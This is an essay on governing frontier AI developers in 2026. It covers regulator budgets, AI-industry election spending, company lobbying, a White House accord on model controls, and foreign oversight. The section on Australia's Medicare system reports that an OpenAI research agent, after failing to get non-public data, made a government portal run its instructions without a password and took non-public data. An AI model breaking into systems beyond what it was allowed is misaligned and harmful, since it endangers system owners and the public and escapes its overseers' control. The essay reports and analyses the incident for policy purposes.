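| Bureau of Industry and Security | $191 million (2024) | Licenses exports |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Tests models if companies agree |
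| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | Enforces the AI Act's rules on models |

OpenAI's search would cost nearly as much in a year as the 2024 budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of goods including chips and machine tools. The EU's office has the broadest powers over models but employs only about as many people as one large team at a frontier developer.

California has started to build expertise. In late 2025 Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). By February 2026 his office was setting up an AI oversight programme (Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*).

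Having only a few developers makes supervision easier, because an agency doesn't have to examine thousands of companies. The agency could also require each developer to pay for its own supervision, as American bank supervisors do. If five companies each paid $100 million a year, the total of $500 million would exceed the FTC's 2024 budget. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fee would be 0.5 percent of revenue. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to intervene earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

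### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees with money from the AI industry fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state ones, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Scripps News reports in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that one of Public First's committees raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

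| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so the figures don't show that it was better at winning elections. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

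Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, so money may not have decided the race. The win also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who withdrew it because OpenAI employees objected so strongly.

Public First also had successes. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, will both enter the House in January. Some politicians disagreed with their backers on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

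The elections therefore suggest that AI companies can't use campaign spending to get a Congress that shares their views, at least while two-thirds of voters expect AI to do more harm than good. But they may not need one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents of regulation can block a bill by persuading 41 senators. Leading the Future's spokesman cited the 60-vote requirement after the election.

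The spending is also cheap for the industry. Leading the Future's $54 million is about one day's revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year. Daily Caller News Foundation quotes the director of a campaign group who thinks the aim was to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding the subject. If she's right, much of the effect would not show up in election results, because the money would have kept some bills from being written.

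### Why companies ask for regulation

Each company supports some rules and opposes others. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI opposed the stricter SB 1047, and in August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had joined certain federal or European schemes. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, but his company xAI later sued to block a Californian law on disclosing training data (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Meta set up its own political committee, partly to counter state regulation, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

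On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. If the call is taken as sincere, the company had just learned from the Hugging Face attack that its own controls were inadequate, and it wanted everyone to have better ones. A developer that wants to be careful has good reason to ask for a law that makes its competitors pay for the same precautions.

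OpenAI may have had a self-serving reason to support a national law, which might replace the state laws and weaken the state officials who were investigating the company. Its later proposal for standards agreed among companies makes this more plausible. But OpenAI could still believe in safety rules while preferring to write them itself.

Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, partly because Amodei wanted safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. A rule that requires what Anthropic already does would cost its competitors more than it costs Anthropic.

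Karpf is especially doubtful about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants companies to let in. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who works alongside its employees for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Bank supervisors, he argues, are effective only because the government requires banks to accept them and can punish the banks. He expects evaluators without that government backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

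Karpf was writing in September, before Amodei's November proposal, which would let regulators block a model and so goes far beyond self-regulation. The proposal's waiting period for using new models in AI research would also probably hold Anthropic back more than most developers, because its own AI appears to have sped up its research so much. This is some evidence of sincerity. That evidence would be stronger if the proposal had a better chance of becoming law soon, since a company loses little by supporting a bill it expects to fail.

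Lawmakers can judge a bill without settling whether the companies supporting it are sincere or self-interested, since either kind of company can support a good law or one that is too weak. They can check whether the bill lets the developer choose its own auditor and whether officials can refuse permission.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Brockman signed for OpenAI, and that executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but didn't sign.

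The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what its models can do, including checks that they don't hack into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. The accord also isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

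The accord is a good test of the argument that a few companies in one country are easy to govern. The president brought the heads of the leading American developers together to sign the same text, which would have been much harder with fifty companies in twenty countries. Every signatory was within reach of American law, and none had moved abroad or seriously threatened to, yet the government chose a voluntary text over a binding one.

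One argument for that choice is that the accord applied on the day it was signed, while Congress has been working on the FRONTIER Act since June. The accord also says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Lawmakers could use the companies' signatures as evidence that the duties are practical.

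The accord may have some unintended legal force. If a company publicly promises an outside audit and doesn't have one, a state attorney general could argue that the promise misled the public. Bonta's suit already makes a similar claim about OpenAI's assurances on testing. But the accord's wording is so general that a company could keep its promise with a very weak audit.

### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare system

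On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent found a way to make the Medicare statistics portal carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

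Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
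| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 109 |

A reporting law would have removed only part of the delay. If Australia had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the first 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and a reporting duty can't shorten that period unless the company also has to monitor its agents better. The Australian government was responsible for the nine days between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office hearing of it.

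At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Australia's parliament can't practically force an American in San Francisco to testify. Kwon came because OpenAI wanted to repair its relations with Australia. The government therefore has some influence, but only over companies that want good relations with it.

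Australia is reviewing whether OpenAI broke Australian criminal law. Hacking into a government computer is a crime there wherever the hacker is. But such laws usually require that a person meant to get unauthorised access, and OpenAI says nobody did. Prosecutors would have to argue that the company was reckless, or rely on an offence that doesn't require intent. They would also need American help to get evidence or arrest anyone in California.

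Australia could also set conditions for selling AI to Australians. It is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. It also expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Companies selling there would probably accept a reporting duty. Stricter conditions would be riskier for Australia because it has only about 27 million people and wants American AI companies to invest. If OpenAI left, Australians would lose ChatGPT, but OpenAI's agents could still reach Australian websites from servers in the United States. The EU has a much larger market and can already demand information and impose fines under its AI Act.

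A foreign government can sue for damage too. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Damages can compensate victims, but only after the harm. Governments' most immediate protection is to repair their own systems. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", so better security at Services Australia might have stopped it.

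None of these measures would have let Australian officials inspect the model before it attacked anything. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI hadn't offered it to anyone in Australia. Only the United States could have inspected it, and no American law required an inspection.

### Rules made without foreign voters

California's complaint against OpenAI mentions the Australian incidents. If Bonta wins, a judge in San Francisco may order changes that make Australians safer. The Australian government would welcome that order, but no Australian official controls the case. Australians can't vote for Bonta, and they would have no say if his successor settled for little.

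Some philosophers, such as Robert Goodin, argue that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. By that standard, Congress alone should not decide how much risk frontier developers may impose on the world. Australians share the danger of a cyberattack or a pandemic, but far less of the tax revenue and company profits that make American lawmakers hesitate to regulate. Congress could therefore accept more risk than Australians would, even if it represented Americans perfectly.

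Other countries have good reason to want Congress to act. Foreigners already have no vote on OpenAI's decisions, a strict American law would protect them better than no law, and an international body that gave everyone a voice might take many years to create. But they still have reason to worry about how Washington might use its power, because a government that can bind every frontier developer can also decide which countries get the best models and on what terms. When the US government suspended access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, its order specifically barred foreign nationals.

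Congress could reduce the problem without giving foreigners a vote. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's emergency office, which has no duty to warn the Australian government. A federal law could require a developer to notify any foreign government whose systems its model had entered within 72 hours, the deadline the FRONTIER Act would set for reporting to American officials. It could also let allied institutes help test unreleased models. Australia would then learn of a breach sooner, but it would still depend on Congress to keep those duties in the law and on American officials to enforce them.
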